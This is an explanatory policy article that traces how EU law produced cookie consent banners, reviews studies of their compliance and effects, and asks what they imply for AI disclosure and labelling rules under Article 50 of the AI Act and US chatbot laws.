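# EU cookie consent banners as a cautionary tale for procedural AI regulation

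## How European law produced the cookie banner

A cookie banner is a pop-up that asks a website's visitors for permission to store cookies, small files that let the site remember them or let advertisers track them across many sites. Banners originate in a 2002 European privacy law and its 2009 amendment, and since about 2018 almost every large website with European visitors has shown one. Legislators wanted to give people control over online tracking, but the usual verdict is that they produced a daily nuisance. Klonick (2025), in *Ban Cookie Banners*, calls the result "a cautionary tale of regulatory failure".

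Critics of AI regulation cite cookie banners as a cautionary tale because many AI rules are structured similarly. They require companies to label, document, assess or audit their systems, but don't specify what results those steps must achieve. Whether the comparison is fair depends on what went wrong with cookies, which is easy to misjudge because the European rule on cookies doesn't mention banners.

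### Cookies and tracking

The web's basic protocol does not link one page request to the next, so an online shop needs some way to recognise a customer's browser if it is to keep items in a basket while the customer continues shopping. Cookies provide this. The site sends a short string of text, which the browser stores and sends back with every later request.

Most web pages also contain material from other companies' servers, which can set their own cookies, known as third-party cookies. Companies came to use these to track people across sites. *Opinion 2/2010 on online behavioural advertising* (2010), by the Article 29 Working Party, an advisory body of the EU's national data protection regulators, describes how this works. A newspaper, for example, rents space on its pages to an advertising network. When a reader opens an article, the page directs their browser to the network's server,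 which returns an advertisement and a cookie containing a unique identifier. The browser sends that cookie back only to the network. But the network also has space on a recipe site and a health forum, and when the same reader visits one of them, the browser sends the same identifier. The network then adds the visit to its profile of the reader. From the pages people read and the advertisements they click, it infers their sex, age range and interests, and sorts them into segments such as "gardening" or "body care".

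The reader in this example meant to visit a newspaper, not an advertising network. Yet the Working Party cited a *New York Times* report that Yahoo's network alone had tracked the average American user about 2,520 times a month at the end of 2007. Some networks also used Flash cookies, a second kind of stored file, to restore ordinary cookies that people had deleted.

A legislature that wants to limit tracking can write a substantive rule, which requires or forbids an outcome or a practice, such as a ban on cross-site tracking. It can also write a procedural rule, which requires a step, such as asking, informing, documenting or auditing, and leaves the outcome open. Europe's cookie rule is procedural, and it has never forbidden a company to track someone who has agreed. The two steps that matter for cookies are notice and consent. Notice is information that a rule requires someone to show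 a person, whether or not the person has anything to decide. Consent, under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), is a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous agreement, shown by a clear action.

### From a right to refuse to a duty to ask

On 13 November 2001, the European Parliament voted to prohibit cookies without the user's explicit consent, the European Audiovisual Observatory reported. The Council, which represents the national governments, preferred to let sites use cookies unless people objected. The advertising industry campaigned to "save the cookies", pointing to their value for online commerce, which Europe was eager to build up. The Council's version prevailed over Parliament's stricter one.

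The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2002/58/EC* (2002), usually called the ePrivacy Directive, set two conditions in Article 5(3) for storing information on a user's device or reading information already there. Anyone doing so had to give the user clear and comprehensive information about the purposes and offer a right to refuse. The article exempted storage that was strictly necessary for a service the user had explicitly requested. The directive did not specify when the right to refuse had to be offered, and in practice websites tended to set the cookie first and explain it somewhere in a privacy policy. The preamble also allowed sites to make access to content conditional on accepting a cookie, and gave ticking a box on a website as an example of how a person might consent.

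Interest in the rule revived in 2007, when Google bought DoubleClick, the largest advertising network, for $3.1 billion and its rivals bought networks of their own. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2009/136/EC* (2009) replaced Article 5(3). The new text allowed storage only if the user "has given his or her consent, having been provided with" the information. Recital 66 in the preamble made this requirement less clear, because it still referred to a right to refuse and added that users might express consent through browser settings where technically possible and effective.

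Several governments agreed with the preamble. They declared in a joint statement that the amended article did not change the existing rule, which gave a right to refuse cookies that serve legitimate purposes. Klonick takes this statement as a sign that the legislators did not intend a consent regime, but it supports a weaker conclusion. The Council of the European Union's *Adoption of the proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament* (2009), an addendum of 17 November 2009, lists twelve states behind the statement, and the Council's *Monthly Summary of Council Acts November 2009* (2010) lists thirteen, with Poland added. That was just under half of the then 27 member states. The Council as a whole did not adopt the statement, Parliament had no part in it, and it did not change the directive's text.

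The advertising industry read the text as the thirteen governments did. According to Research Live's *IAB Europe says nothing to fear from EU cookie rules*, the trade association announced that the EU had kept the opt-out regime and that ordinary browser controls would satisfy the consent requirement. Struan Robertson, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, replied in the firm's news service Out-Law that he could not see how the new wording meant anything other than prior consent. He pointed out that a rejected draft of Article 5(3) had mentioned browser settings, and that the legislators had moved the reference to a recital, which carries less legal weight than an article.

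The regulators agreed with Robertson. In its opinion of June 2010, the Article 29 Working Party held that consent must come before the network places the cookie, because the amendment had replaced the "right to refuse" with "consent" and referred to the giving of information in the past tense. (Klonick dates the demand for prior consent to 2011, a year too late.) The Working Party also explained why browser settings would rarely count as consent. Three of the four major browsers accepted all cookies by default, and a person who had never changed a setting had not expressed a wish. Flash cookies could undo whatever choice the person did make. And agreeing to all future cookies, from anyone and for any purpose, was not specific consent.

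The Working Party prescribed no technology, but instead urged browser makers to ship browsers that refuse third-party cookies until the user decides otherwise. It also foresaw that people might face too many notices, and suggested that consenting once to an advertising network's cookie could cover the network's later readings of it, provided that the consent expired after a time and was easy to revoke. Under this plan, people would have answered each advertising network occasionally, rather than each website as they do today.

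In July 2011 the Article 29 Working Party issued a general opinion on consent that again required consent before processing begins, as Fieldfisher's *The gold standard for consent* (2011) summarised it. That December it rejected the advertising industry's own code of practice, according to the Hunton Privacy Blog's *Article 29 Working Party Rejects Industry Self-Regulatory Code on Online Behavioral Advertising* (2011). But the Working Party could only advise. A directive binds through national laws, and these diverged: Britain at first accepted implied consent, while the Netherlands pressed for an active yes. Companies that served the whole continent needed one practice that would be accepted nearly everywhere, and the early banner they adopted presented a notice as consent. By Klonick's account, they settled on a prominent notice, a link to a cookie policy, some means of controlling the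 cookies that were not necessary, and the convention that a visitor who stayed on the site had agreed.

The GDPR, which took effect on 25 May 2018, removed the legal basis for banners announcing that "by continuing to browse you consent", although it does not mention cookie banners. The ePrivacy Directive takes its definition of consent from general data protection law, so the meaning of consent to cookies changed when the GDPR replaced the 1995 data protection directive, although Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive stayed the same. Article 4(11) of the GDPR requires a clear affirmative act, and recital 32 rules out silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes. The GDPR also allowed fines of up to 4 per cent of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whereas earlier penalties had been easier to ignore.

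On 1 October 2019, the Grand Chamber of the Court of Justice of the European Union settled the remaining doubt about pre-ticked boxes in *Planet49*. Interpreting the ePrivacy Directive together with both the old and the new data protection law, it decided that a website does not obtain valid consent to cookies through a pre-ticked box that users must untick to refuse. Websites now had to ask users for consent and wait for them to actively give it.

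### When a website needs to ask

An online teapot shop that sets a single cookie, to keep track of the basket, does not need a cookie banner. The customer asked for the basket and it does not work without the cookie, so the exemption for strictly necessary storage applies. The Working Party confirmed this reading in a 2012 opinion. *Article 29 WP’s opinion on the cookie exemptions*, a summary by EDRi, an association of digital rights groups, lists shopping-cart cookies among those that need no consent and third-party advertising cookies among those that do. Under the GDPR, the shop must still tell its customers what it does with their names and addresses.

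The shop then joins an advertising network so that people who looked at a teapot will see it again on other sites. It adds a few lines of the network's code to its pages. Each visitor's browser now contacts the network's server, which sends its own cookie. The visitor didn't request that cookie and the shop works without it, so Article 5(3) requires consent before the cookie arrives. The shop has to hold back the network's code until the visitor agrees, so it displays a banner asking for consent.

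The shop could not avoid asking for consent by making the basket cookie double as an advertising identifier. Hunton's *Article 29 Working Party Issues Opinion Cookie Consent Exemption*, a law firm's note on the same 2012 opinion, explains that a cookie is fully exempt from the consent requirement only if every purpose it serves is exempt. The shop could remove the banner if it left the network and advertised on pages about tea instead, because advertisements can be matched to a page's subject without tracking the reader.

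*Open Letter* (2026), from the Austrian activist Max Schrems's privacy group noyb, states that EU law prohibits online tracking by default and does not require banners, which it calls the tracking industry's tool for "malicious compliance". noyb is right about the law, because the rule requires consent for tracking, and a company that does not track people does not need to ask for it.

The claim understates the responsibility of legislators and regulators. They required consent for tracking, and many websites depend on advertising that tracks users. Regulators had good reasons to reject default browser settings as consent, but no law then required anyone to build a better setting or obey one. A box on the page was the cheapest way left to comply, and the preamble to the 2002 directive had already given ticking a box as an example of consent. The industry chose the banner and its design, including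 the dark patterns (designs that steer people towards "accept") for which it became notorious, but the law had left the industry that choice.

Banners soon spread beyond Europe. Lawyers call this kind of spread the "Brussels Effect", Anu Bradford's term for the EU's power to set global standards because companies need access to its market. Large firms found it simpler to show one interface everywhere, Klonick writes, so people in Asia and Latin America began to see consent requests that only European law required. Many countries also modelled their own privacy laws on the GDPR. Under a California law that took effect in 2020, by contrast, companies may sell personal data until the person objects, and must provide a link for objecting. Many companies adapted their European banners to handle both consent and objections.

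### The attempt at repair

The idea of asking people for consent once, in the browser, is about as old as the banner. A person sets a preference, and the browser automatically sends it as a signal to every site. Some browsers introduced such a signal, called Do Not Track, more than fifteen years ago, according to *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten* (Dachwitz, 2026), an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org. Advertisers ignored it. In the late 2010s, the European Parliament tried to make a similar signal binding but failed against heavy industry resistance. Germany later created a legal framework for services that manage consent for users, but a ministry made sure at the last moment that websites could disregard these services' signals. The German regulator has so far certified one such service.

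The European Commission took up the idea again on 19 November 2025 in the Digital Omnibus, a package of two proposals to amend EU law. The one on AI, which mainly postpones duties under the EU's AI Act, became Regulation 2026/1744 and has been in force since July 2026. The one on data, which contains the cookie provisions, has still not been adopted.

*Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes the Commission's proposal. A new Article 88a would move the consent rule into the GDPR for cookies that involve personal data, while other cookies would stay under Article 5(3). Sites could measure their audience in aggregate or protect their security without asking for consent. When they did have to ask, they would have to let people refuse with one click, and they could not ask again for six months after a refusal. The teapot shop could count its visitors freely but would still need consent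 for its advertising network. Article 88b would remove many consent requests from web pages by requiring sites to honour consent or refusal sent by a browser or operating system in machine-readable form. Media companies would be exempt because the Commission did not want to endanger the advertising income of journalism.

In support of Article 88b, the campaign group noyb points out that browsers already send every site their user's preferred language, and that California and many other American states already require companies to respect privacy signals. It expects the change to save Europeans hundreds of millions of hours a year. In June 2026 a group of academics from European universities argued in an open letter, quoted by Dachwitz, that the present system fails the people it is meant to protect and that signals are technically feasible.

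The American browser signal, Global Privacy Control, is a single value attached to the browser's requests, and in effect it can express only an objection. That suits California, where tracking is lawful until someone objects, but European law requires people to agree first. Their agreement must also be specific, and the Working Party complained in 2010 that browser settings did not meet that requirement. *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix* (Rijo, 2026) reports a peer-reviewed study of May 2026 which found that Global Privacy Control could reduce European banners but could not eliminate them unless legislators clarified the law. A rival design, Advanced Data Protection Control, lets a person agree to particular purposes and particular companies. The Commission's text is similar in that people would manage their choices site by site. A signal of this kind would make refusing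 nearly effortless while agreeing would still take some attention, which advertisers have reason to dislike.

Google led the lobbying against Article 88b, according to noyb. Do Not Track, an earlier browser signal, failed because advertisers were free to ignore it. Article 88b would take that freedom away, so critics who cite the failure of Do Not Track have a weak argument against the article. The exemption for media companies seems a better target, since news sites would go on showing banners to everyone.

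The governments were still unconvinced, with Germany and France among the opponents. On 18 June 2026 Cyprus, which held the Council's rotating presidency, removed Article 88b from the Council's negotiating text. On 10 September nineteen organisations, businesses and academics, including noyb, the European Consumer Organisation and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, published a joint letter under the slogan "Kill the cookie banner". They regard most of the data proposal as an attack on privacy but want to keep this article. According to Rijo, they asked Ireland, which had taken over the presidency, to put the article back into its next draft; the doubting governments to reconsider; Parliament's two lead negotiators to build a compromise from amendments already proposed; and the Commission to fight for its own proposal.

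As of 12 October 2026, the data proposal had not reached the trilogue, the negotiation in which Parliament and the Council agree on a common text. Until they do, the 2009 wording of Article 5(3) still governs cookies.

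## What the banners achieved and why they fell short

A cookie banner can fail because the website offers no lawful choice, steers visitors toward one answer, or ignores the answer they give. Even when none of this happens, companies may track people as much as before because most visitors agree to it. Researchers who measured these problems separately found that banners have improved since 2018, but found much less evidence that websites obey visitors' answers.

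### Whether banners meet the law

*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) used a program to examine the 10,000 most visited websites in the UK in September 2019, sixteen months after the GDPR took effect. The program could read the banners of 680 sites, all of which used ready-made banners from one of five large consent management platforms. The team checked whether visitors had to do something to consent, whether refusing everything took no more clicks than accepting everything, and whether all optional boxes were left unticked in advance. Only 11.8 per cent of the sites met all three conditions. Half had no button for refusing everything, and about a third treated scrolling, or merely visiting, as consent. Because the law requires more than these three conditions, at most 11.8 per cent of the sample complied with it.

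Reject options have since become more common, but many banners still lack one. *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) used archived copies of websites from 30 European countries to follow 2,479 sites that showed a banner throughout. The share offering both an accept and a reject option rose from 2.94 per cent in September 2018 to 30.66 per cent six years later. The software missed many banners, so the trend is more reliable than the exact percentages. *Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance* (Bouhoula, Kubicek and colleagues, 2024) examined 97,000 sites that were popular in Europe in March 2023. Of the notices with an accept button, 56.7 per cent had no reject button. Between a quarter and a third of the sites that used advertising or analytics cookies showed no notice.

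*When the Abyss Looks Back* (Singh, Jin and Kim, 2026) reports a search for newer dark patterns, run between January and October 2025, which found 838 banners on a list of European sites. On 61 per cent of these, refusing took more clicks than accepting or was impossible. The equivalent share in the 2019 sample was 87 per cent, but the two samples differ too much to measure the improvement. Visitors had to pay to refuse on 8 per cent of the banners, and on 42 per cent the software found no way to withdraw consent later.

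Some of the counts by Singh and colleagues are less reliable. They find a dark pattern on 99 per cent of banners because the first page does not define cookies, but the law does not expressly require a definition. They also report no banners with a highlighted accept button, whereas Bouhoula and colleagues found that the accept and refuse buttons differed in colour or lettering on two-thirds of the sites where they could compare them.

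Measured compliance also depends on how researchers classify doubtful designs. *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (2025) rates over 40 per cent of banners on European sites, or shown to European visitors, as fully compliant and under 30 per cent as non-compliant. The rest, which fall in between, include paywalls that let visitors choose between tracking and a fee. The paper treats these as probably lawful, while Singh and colleagues count them as a dark pattern.

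### How design moves the choice

To measure the effect of design, Nouwens and colleagues gave 40 people in the United States a browser extension that inserted a consent pop-up on every fourth page they visited. Each person saw eight designs several times as they browsed. Removing the "reject all" button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Listing individual purposes or companies on the first page lowered it by 8 to 20 points. People ignored the pop-up far more often when it did not block the page, but blocking made no difference to the answers they gave.

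Forty people, mostly young and university-educated, are a small sample, but other experiments had similar results. Klonick cites a larger one by Bielova and colleagues from 2024, in which dark patterns pushed people towards accepting and made them less likely to look at the alternatives. In an earlier experiment by Utz and colleagues, summarised by Nouwens and colleagues, acceptance rose from 0.16 per cent to 83.55 per cent when the options were already selected. The Court of Justice ruled out that design in *Planet49*, but a website can still put the reject button on a second page, where few visitors may look for it. In the browser-extension experiment, 93 per cent of interactions never went beyond the first page.

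People also overestimate how carefully they choose. *Senseful Consense* (Bećirović, Dao and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of about 1,000 internet users by the German firm Bitkom Research, in which 33 per cent said they customise their cookie settings. When the company Advance Metrics recorded what visitors did in 2023, 0.4 per cent opened the detailed settings, 68 per cent ignored or closed the banner, 25.4 per cent accepted everything and 5.3 per cent refused everything. The populations differ, and the company's figures have not been peer reviewed, but in the experiment by Nouwens and colleagues, too, almost nobody gave the specific consent that the GDPR requires: only 17 of 1,280 answers selected particular purposes or companies.

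Critics usually attribute this to consent fatigue, the habit of clicking through requests unread because there are so many. In the Bitkom survey 76 per cent of users said banners annoyed them, and a YouGov survey for the internet industry's eco Association found that 82 per cent of Germans were tired of them. Neither survey shows that repetition causes the careless clicking. Nouwens and colleagues could not tell whether their participants were tired, uninterested in the details or unable to judge them.

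### What happens after a refusal

A refusal matters only if the website acts on it. Bouhoula and colleagues built a crawler that clicked "reject", browsed several pages and recorded the cookies each site set. A second program classified the cookies by purpose, and the team counted a violation only if it found at least two for advertising or analytics. By this measure, 65.4 per cent of the 16,231 sites with a reject button violated the user's refusal. In a manual check of 500 sites, about nine in ten of the violations the software flagged were correct, but it missed more than a third of the real ones.

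Some websites argue that they have a "legitimate interest" in tracking, which can replace consent under the GDPR. A task force of European regulators rejected this argument for cookies, and only 16 per cent of the offending sites relied on it. The most popular sites were more likely to show a notice and a reject button, but also more likely to ignore refusals. Among sites with a reject button, 70 per cent of those in each country's top 1,000 ignored refusals, compared with 57 per cent of much less popular sites.

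Singh and colleagues report finding cookies after refusal on only 23 per cent of European banners in 2025. Their percentage covers all banners, including those that offer no way to refuse, so it is not evidence of a sharp improvement.

Withdrawing consent works little better. For *Johnny Can't Revoke Consent Either* (2024), Kancherla, Santos and colleagues accepted cookies on popular websites between March and June 2024 and then revoked their consent. On 69 of the 120 sites where they could test the effect, the advertising and analytics cookies remained. Of the 281 sites they examined that used common consent platforms, 101 had notified other companies of the original consent but not of its withdrawal.

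### Whether tracking fell

The early evidence reviewed by Nouwens and colleagues shows a modest decrease in tracking. One study followed websites for four years after the 2009 amendment and found that the share breaking the rule stayed constant, with 49 per cent placing cookies before consent. After the GDPR, Sanchez-Rola and colleagues examined 2,000 high-traffic sites and concluded that consent platforms had reduced tracking, but 90 per cent of the sites still used cookies that could identify individuals. Sørensen and Kosta found fewer third-party trackers in September 2018 than in February, mainly on private companies' sites, with the largest change in advertising.

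These gains are real but hard to attribute to consent. Sanchez-Rola and colleagues saw the same effect on European and American sites, and a company may drop a tracker because its lawyers are worried, whatever visitors click. Tracking was still normal in 2023. Bouhoula and colleagues found advertising or analytics cookies on about three-quarters of the sites they crawled, and 73 per cent of the sites with a notice set such cookies before the visitor had responded to it.

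Klonick argues that even a fall in cookies would mean little, and that banners increasingly regulate the wrong thing, because advertisers have moved to other methods such as fingerprinting, which recognises a device by its characteristics. But Article 5(3) covers reading information from a device as well as storing it, so it applies to fingerprinting too, as Nouwens and colleagues note. Cookies have also lasted longer than predicted. Google announced in 2020 that Chrome would drop third-party cookies, but had abandoned the plan by 2025.

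### The cost in time

The best-known estimate of the time banners take up is that Europeans spend 575 million hours a year clicking on them, which Klonick converts into 287,500 full-time jobs. The hours figure comes from Legiscope, a firm that sells compliance services. Brands (2024), in *Europeans spend 575 Million hours per year clicking cookie banners*, repeated it on an analytics company's blog without giving the calculation. Legiscope has since dropped the figure, and its *Cookie Banner Fatigue* now states that nobody can infer a reliable total for the EU without measuring how often people see banners and how long they spend on them.

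According to Klonick, the estimate of 575 million hours a year is scaled up from the EU's population, the number of sites people visit and the average time per banner. Divided among roughly 450 million inhabitants, it comes to 77 minutes per person a year. If a banner takes five seconds, each person must see about 920 a year, or two to three a day, which is believable. Halving the time to 2.5 seconds would reduce the total to 287.5 million hours and the number of jobs to about 144,000. The time per banner is the least certain input, since many visitors ignore the banner altogether.

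The European Commission used similar arithmetic to support consent through the browser. Euronews (2026) reports that the Commission multiplied visits by seconds to estimate productivity savings of about €4.98 billion a year, a figure Euronews considers slightly inflated. The Commission also expects businesses to save €820 million and public bodies €320 million because they would no longer need their own consent systems.

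Most of the nuisance falls on Europeans. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026) finds that even the same popular sites show banners much less often outside the EU, although Klonick writes that firms adopted them worldwide. In eight non-EU countries, between 37 and 46 per cent of these sites had a banner, well below the share in Germany and Spain. Among the sites most popular in South Korea, only 1.8 per cent had one.

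### Abolish the banner or enforce the rule

Klonick wants the EU to abolish cookie banners by ending the requirement of notice and consent for tracking. She does not want to repair them because she thinks even a fairer banner would give people the impossible task of judging data practices they have no time to understand. She cites McDonald and Cranor's calculation that reading every privacy policy a person encounters in a year would take 244 hours, and an experiment in which 98 per cent of participants accepted fictitious terms that required them to surrender their firstborn child. She also argues that companies can point to the click as proof of consent, while users get used to giving away their privacy.

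She suggests replacing banners with direct limits on practices such as cross-site profiling, duties of loyalty towards users, protective default settings and enforceable browser signals. She also concedes that banners made a hidden practice visible and taught people that they had rights over their data. The rule also applies equally to every website, although compliance costs small sites proportionally more.

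The weak point in her plan is its timing. Most of her substitutes are not yet law, and repealing the consent requirement first would remove a protection from people who now refuse cookies on sites that respect their choice. The Commission's proposal for browser signals keeps the requirement but lets people give their answer through the browser.

Others blame weak enforcement and manipulative design, and France is the best test of that explanation. On 31 December 2021 the French data protection authority, CNIL, fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million. DW's *France fines Google, Facebook over cookies* (2022) reported the announcement on 6 January 2022; Klonick dates the fines a year too early. Visitors to facebook.com, google.fr and youtube.com could accept cookies with one click but needed several to refuse. According to SCL's *French data protection regulator fines Google and Facebook*,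 CNIL reasoned that people expect to reach a website quickly, so the extra clicks influenced their choice. The companies had three months to change their banners, after which each day of delay would cost €100,000 (DLA Piper, 2022).

Google redesigned its banner across the EU, and Meta, Facebook's parent company, made similar changes outside France. Other websites followed. Dimova and colleagues found that 16 per cent more French sites offered a reject option in March 2022, and a further 22 per cent did by September. They found no comparable jump after CNIL published its recommendations in 2020, or when the grace period for following them ended in March 2021. Private pressure also worked. In May 2021 noyb brought complaints against 500 websites that used the consent platform OneTrust, and by August 42 per cent had fixed the problems.

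The comparison between countries is less clear. Dimova and colleagues found that reject options were more common where regulators had brought more cases (a correlation of 0.42), but the correlation with published guidance was stronger (0.62). Denmark had the highest share of banners with a reject option, 61 per cent in 2024, and no recorded fines. Slovakia reached 43 per cent with no recorded cases. A co-author of the study works for CNIL, which has an interest in the finding that regulators matter, but the timing of the jump in France is hard to explain without the regulator's influence.

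Enforcement can change banners quickly, but it has not made them understandable. The study of French sites measured buttons, which are weak evidence of whether a site stops tracking.

### Four features that critics blame

**People cannot use the notice they are given.** The sites that Nouwens and colleagues examined in 2019 listed a median of 315 outside companies, and the descriptions of these companies averaged about 8,000 words per site, or 32 minutes of reading. Bećirović and colleagues analysed the banner texts of 200 websites and found that they required a college graduate's reading level. Plain language could lower this to a twelve-year-old's level but could not restore information that the banners had left out. Unusable notices make consent uninformed. They matter less for refusal, because someone who understands nothing about advertising networks can still press a working reject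 button.

**The regulated firm designs the procedure and gains when it fails.** A website that earns money from tracking decides where to put the reject button, and moving it off the first page can raise consent by more than 20 percentage points. The banner's supplier may make it easy to weaken the procedure. Nouwens and colleagues found that popular consent platforms let clients choose implied consent even for visitors from the EU, where it was unlawful. The website owner's decision still matters, because sites using the same platform make different choices. In 2024, 55 per cent of Cookiebot banners had a reject option.

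**The charge that authorities check form and not effect is only partly fair.** The best-known French fines concerned the number of clicks, but CNIL also punishes sites that ignore refusals, and Legiscope lists such failures among the grounds for CNIL's 21 cookie sanctions in 2025. The two kinds of check produce very different results. Matte and colleagues examined the consent signals that websites recorded and found that 5 per cent registered a yes after a refusal. Bouhoula and colleagues looked at the cookies on sites using the same industry framework and found that 82 per cent of those with a reject button still set advertising or analytics cookies after a refusal. Checking effects need not be expensive. The crawler Bouhoula and colleagues used ran on one consumer-grade computer at 300 websites an hour, fast enough to cover the whole list of 97,000 in about two weeks.

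Klonick argues that banners displace stronger rules. Legislators can point to them as proof that they have acted, and companies that have paid for compliance prefer to keep the rule they know. Political effort that might have gone into limiting behavioural advertising then goes into adjusting banners. She supports this mainly with other scholars' arguments about disclosure, and names no stronger law that failed because banners existed. She also thinks that the awareness banners created helped the GDPR and California's privacy law win acceptance, which counts against her argument. And the companies that fought binding browser signals would have had the same reason to do so without banners.

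## Notices and labels for people who use AI

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and to label some AI-generated content. A *Financial Times* headline that month called this AI's "cookie banner" moment, according to *AI's 'Cookie Banner' Moment* by the law firm Cooley. The newspaper's article quoted Cooley partner Patrick Van Eecke as saying only that the Act had felt abstract until then and that consumers would now begin to see labels.

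Muhammad Irfan (2026), a computing lecturer who researches deepfakes (realistic fakes made with AI), writes in *AI Disclosure Labels Risk Becoming Digital Background Noise* that many cookie banners became "a ritual that trains users to accept or ignore without understanding". He thinks AI labels are on track to repeat the mistake, with more at stake during an election or a breaking news event.

The critics argue that a notice helps only people who pay attention to it and can act on it. They say AI notices will be frequent and give people little to act on, so people will ignore them, while the companies that display them will count as having complied.

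Some who warn that people will ignore too many labels would benefit from fewer of them. Caroline Giegerich of the IAB, an advertising trade body, said in Beet.TV's *IAB's Caroline Giegerich Over-Labeling AI Use Could Create Consumer Fatigue* (2026) that consumers will tune out if companies label everything, and that labels could hurt advertisers. PPC Land's *Meta faces 3% turnover fines in 5 days* reports that Meta warned against "overwhelming people" with different labels. The worry extends beyond industry. When the EU was drafting its code of practice on AI labels, participants had to consider whether users would ignore labels that appeared too often, and Helberger, Miotto and Cools (2025) answered that question in a written submission.

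### Why notices fail, and a defence of them

*The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), by the American legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, argues that a disclosure rule works only if lawmakers choose the right information, companies present it properly, and people read it, understand it and use it in a decision. Each new notice also competes with all the others for people's time, so a notice that would be useful alone may be useless as one of hundreds.

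Daniel Solove argued in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013) that even careful people cannot manage their privacy one company at a time, because there are too many companies and the harm often comes from combining pieces of data that seemed harmless on their own. This difficulty is specific to consent, so it explains a good deal about cookie banners but applies poorly to AI notices. Someone who learns that a chatbot is a chatbot does not have to predict where their data will go or authorise anything.

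Ryan Calo defended notices in *Against Notice Skepticism in Privacy (and Elsewhere)* (2012). He thought the sceptics had judged notice by its worst form, the long text, and proposed "visceral" notices that work through experience. For example, the shutter sound of a phone camera alerts bystanders that someone is taking a picture, and an artificial engine noise warns pedestrians of an electric car.

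An obviously synthetic voice would be a visceral notice that a caller is a machine. A lifelike avatar, by contrast, suggests a person even beside text that identifies it as AI. The cookie experiments support Calo insofar as design strongly affected people's choices, but they also show the limit of his reply, because the websites chose the designs.

### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 of the AI Act places two duties on providers, who develop AI systems, or have them developed, and offer them under their own name. It places two more on deployers, who use AI systems professionally.

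| Who must act | What they must do | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Providers of systems that interact directly with people | Design the system so that people know they are dealing with AI | Cases where this is obvious |
| Providers of systems that generate or alter audio, images, video or text | Mark the output in a form that software can read, and make a means of detection available | Standard editing, such as correcting grammar |
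| Deployers of systems that infer emotions, or sort people into categories by face or voice | Tell the people exposed that the system is operating | Certain uses against crime |
| Deployers who publish deepfakes, or AI text on matters of public interest | Disclose that AI made or altered the content | Text that a person has reviewed and for which someone holds editorial responsibility; lighter rules for evident art and satire |

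Only providers of generative systems already on the market before 2 August had a transition period. They had until 2 December 2026 to begin marking their output, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Breaches of any of the four duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a more lenient rule for small companies.

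A voluntary code of practice, published in June 2026, sets out how to mark and label content. The European Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories of the part on marking. Signatories can show compliance by following the code, while other companies have to justify their own methods and can expect more questions from the authorities. The code does not cover the duty to tell people they are talking to AI. Companies have only the Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) for that duty, and these are not binding.

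The guidelines rule out several methods familiar from older privacy notices. A company cannot rely on a sentence in its terms and conditions, a general statement that "Services on this website use AI", a vague word such as "assistant", or a technical remark that the system uses a large language model. Sounds and tones may support a spoken notice but cannot replace it, so a purely visceral notice would fail. The guidelines also mention "banner blindness" and advise companies to fit notices to the context so that people do not get used to them.

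### A chatbot in the teapot shop

Suppose the online teapot shop buys a customer-service chatbot from a software company. The software company is the provider and must give customers the notice. If the shop had commissioned the chatbot and run it under its own name, the shop would have to give it.

The guidelines limit the exception for obvious cases to those with "almost no doubt left", so the provider cannot argue that everyone recognises a chatbot. Under the guidelines, the exception does not cover helpdesk chatbots if users may mistake the replies for a person's. Calling the chatbot "Polly, your tea assistant" would not be enough. In most cases, it is likely to be enough to tell customers in a prominent line at the start of the chat that they are talking to an AI system.

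A customer then writes that a teapot arrived broken, and asks whether Polly is a person. The system has to disclose that it is AI. The European Commission also expects reminders during the conversation in riskier situations, which include complaints as well as health, legal and financial advice. Because the chatbot generates text, the software company has to mark that text so that software can detect that it is AI-generated.

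The shop, as deployer, must give its own notice only if it goes further, for example by using the system to judge how angry callers are from their voices. One product can trigger all four duties. DLA Piper's *Show your work* (2026) describes a hypothetical financial firm's talking avatar that analyses customers' faces for stress and also writes market commentary, which the firm publishes without a proper editorial check.

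The notice helps the customer with the broken teapot a little. They know that a promised refund may be a machine's mistake, so they can ask for written confirmation or try to reach an employee. However, Article 50 does not entitle them to speak to a person, and if the shop offers no other contact, there is little they can do with the information.

### Notices on request and on a timer

American states have timed the notice differently. Utah relies partly on customers to ask whether they are dealing with AI. Margaret Woolley Busse, the official in charge of the state's disclosure rules, told Michigan Public (2025) that people who want to know "can ask. And the chatbot has to say." A notice given on request causes no fatigue, but it helps only people who already suspect they are dealing with AI.

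California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to disclose that a chatbot is AI wherever a reasonable person might take it for human. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind the user at least every three hours of continuous use that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. New York requires a reminder every three hours for users of any age.

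Of the AI notices, these reminders seem the most likely to be ignored, as cookie banners are. Most people who choose a companion chatbot know that it is software, so they learn nothing new from the repeated statement. If the reminders help, it will probably be because they interrupt long sessions. California also requires operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and to take measures to keep sexually explicit images from minors.

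### Whether labels change minds

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (2026), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had written it, and gave the rest no label. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. The labels did not significantly affect this shift, how accurate people judged the message to be, or whether they intended to share it.

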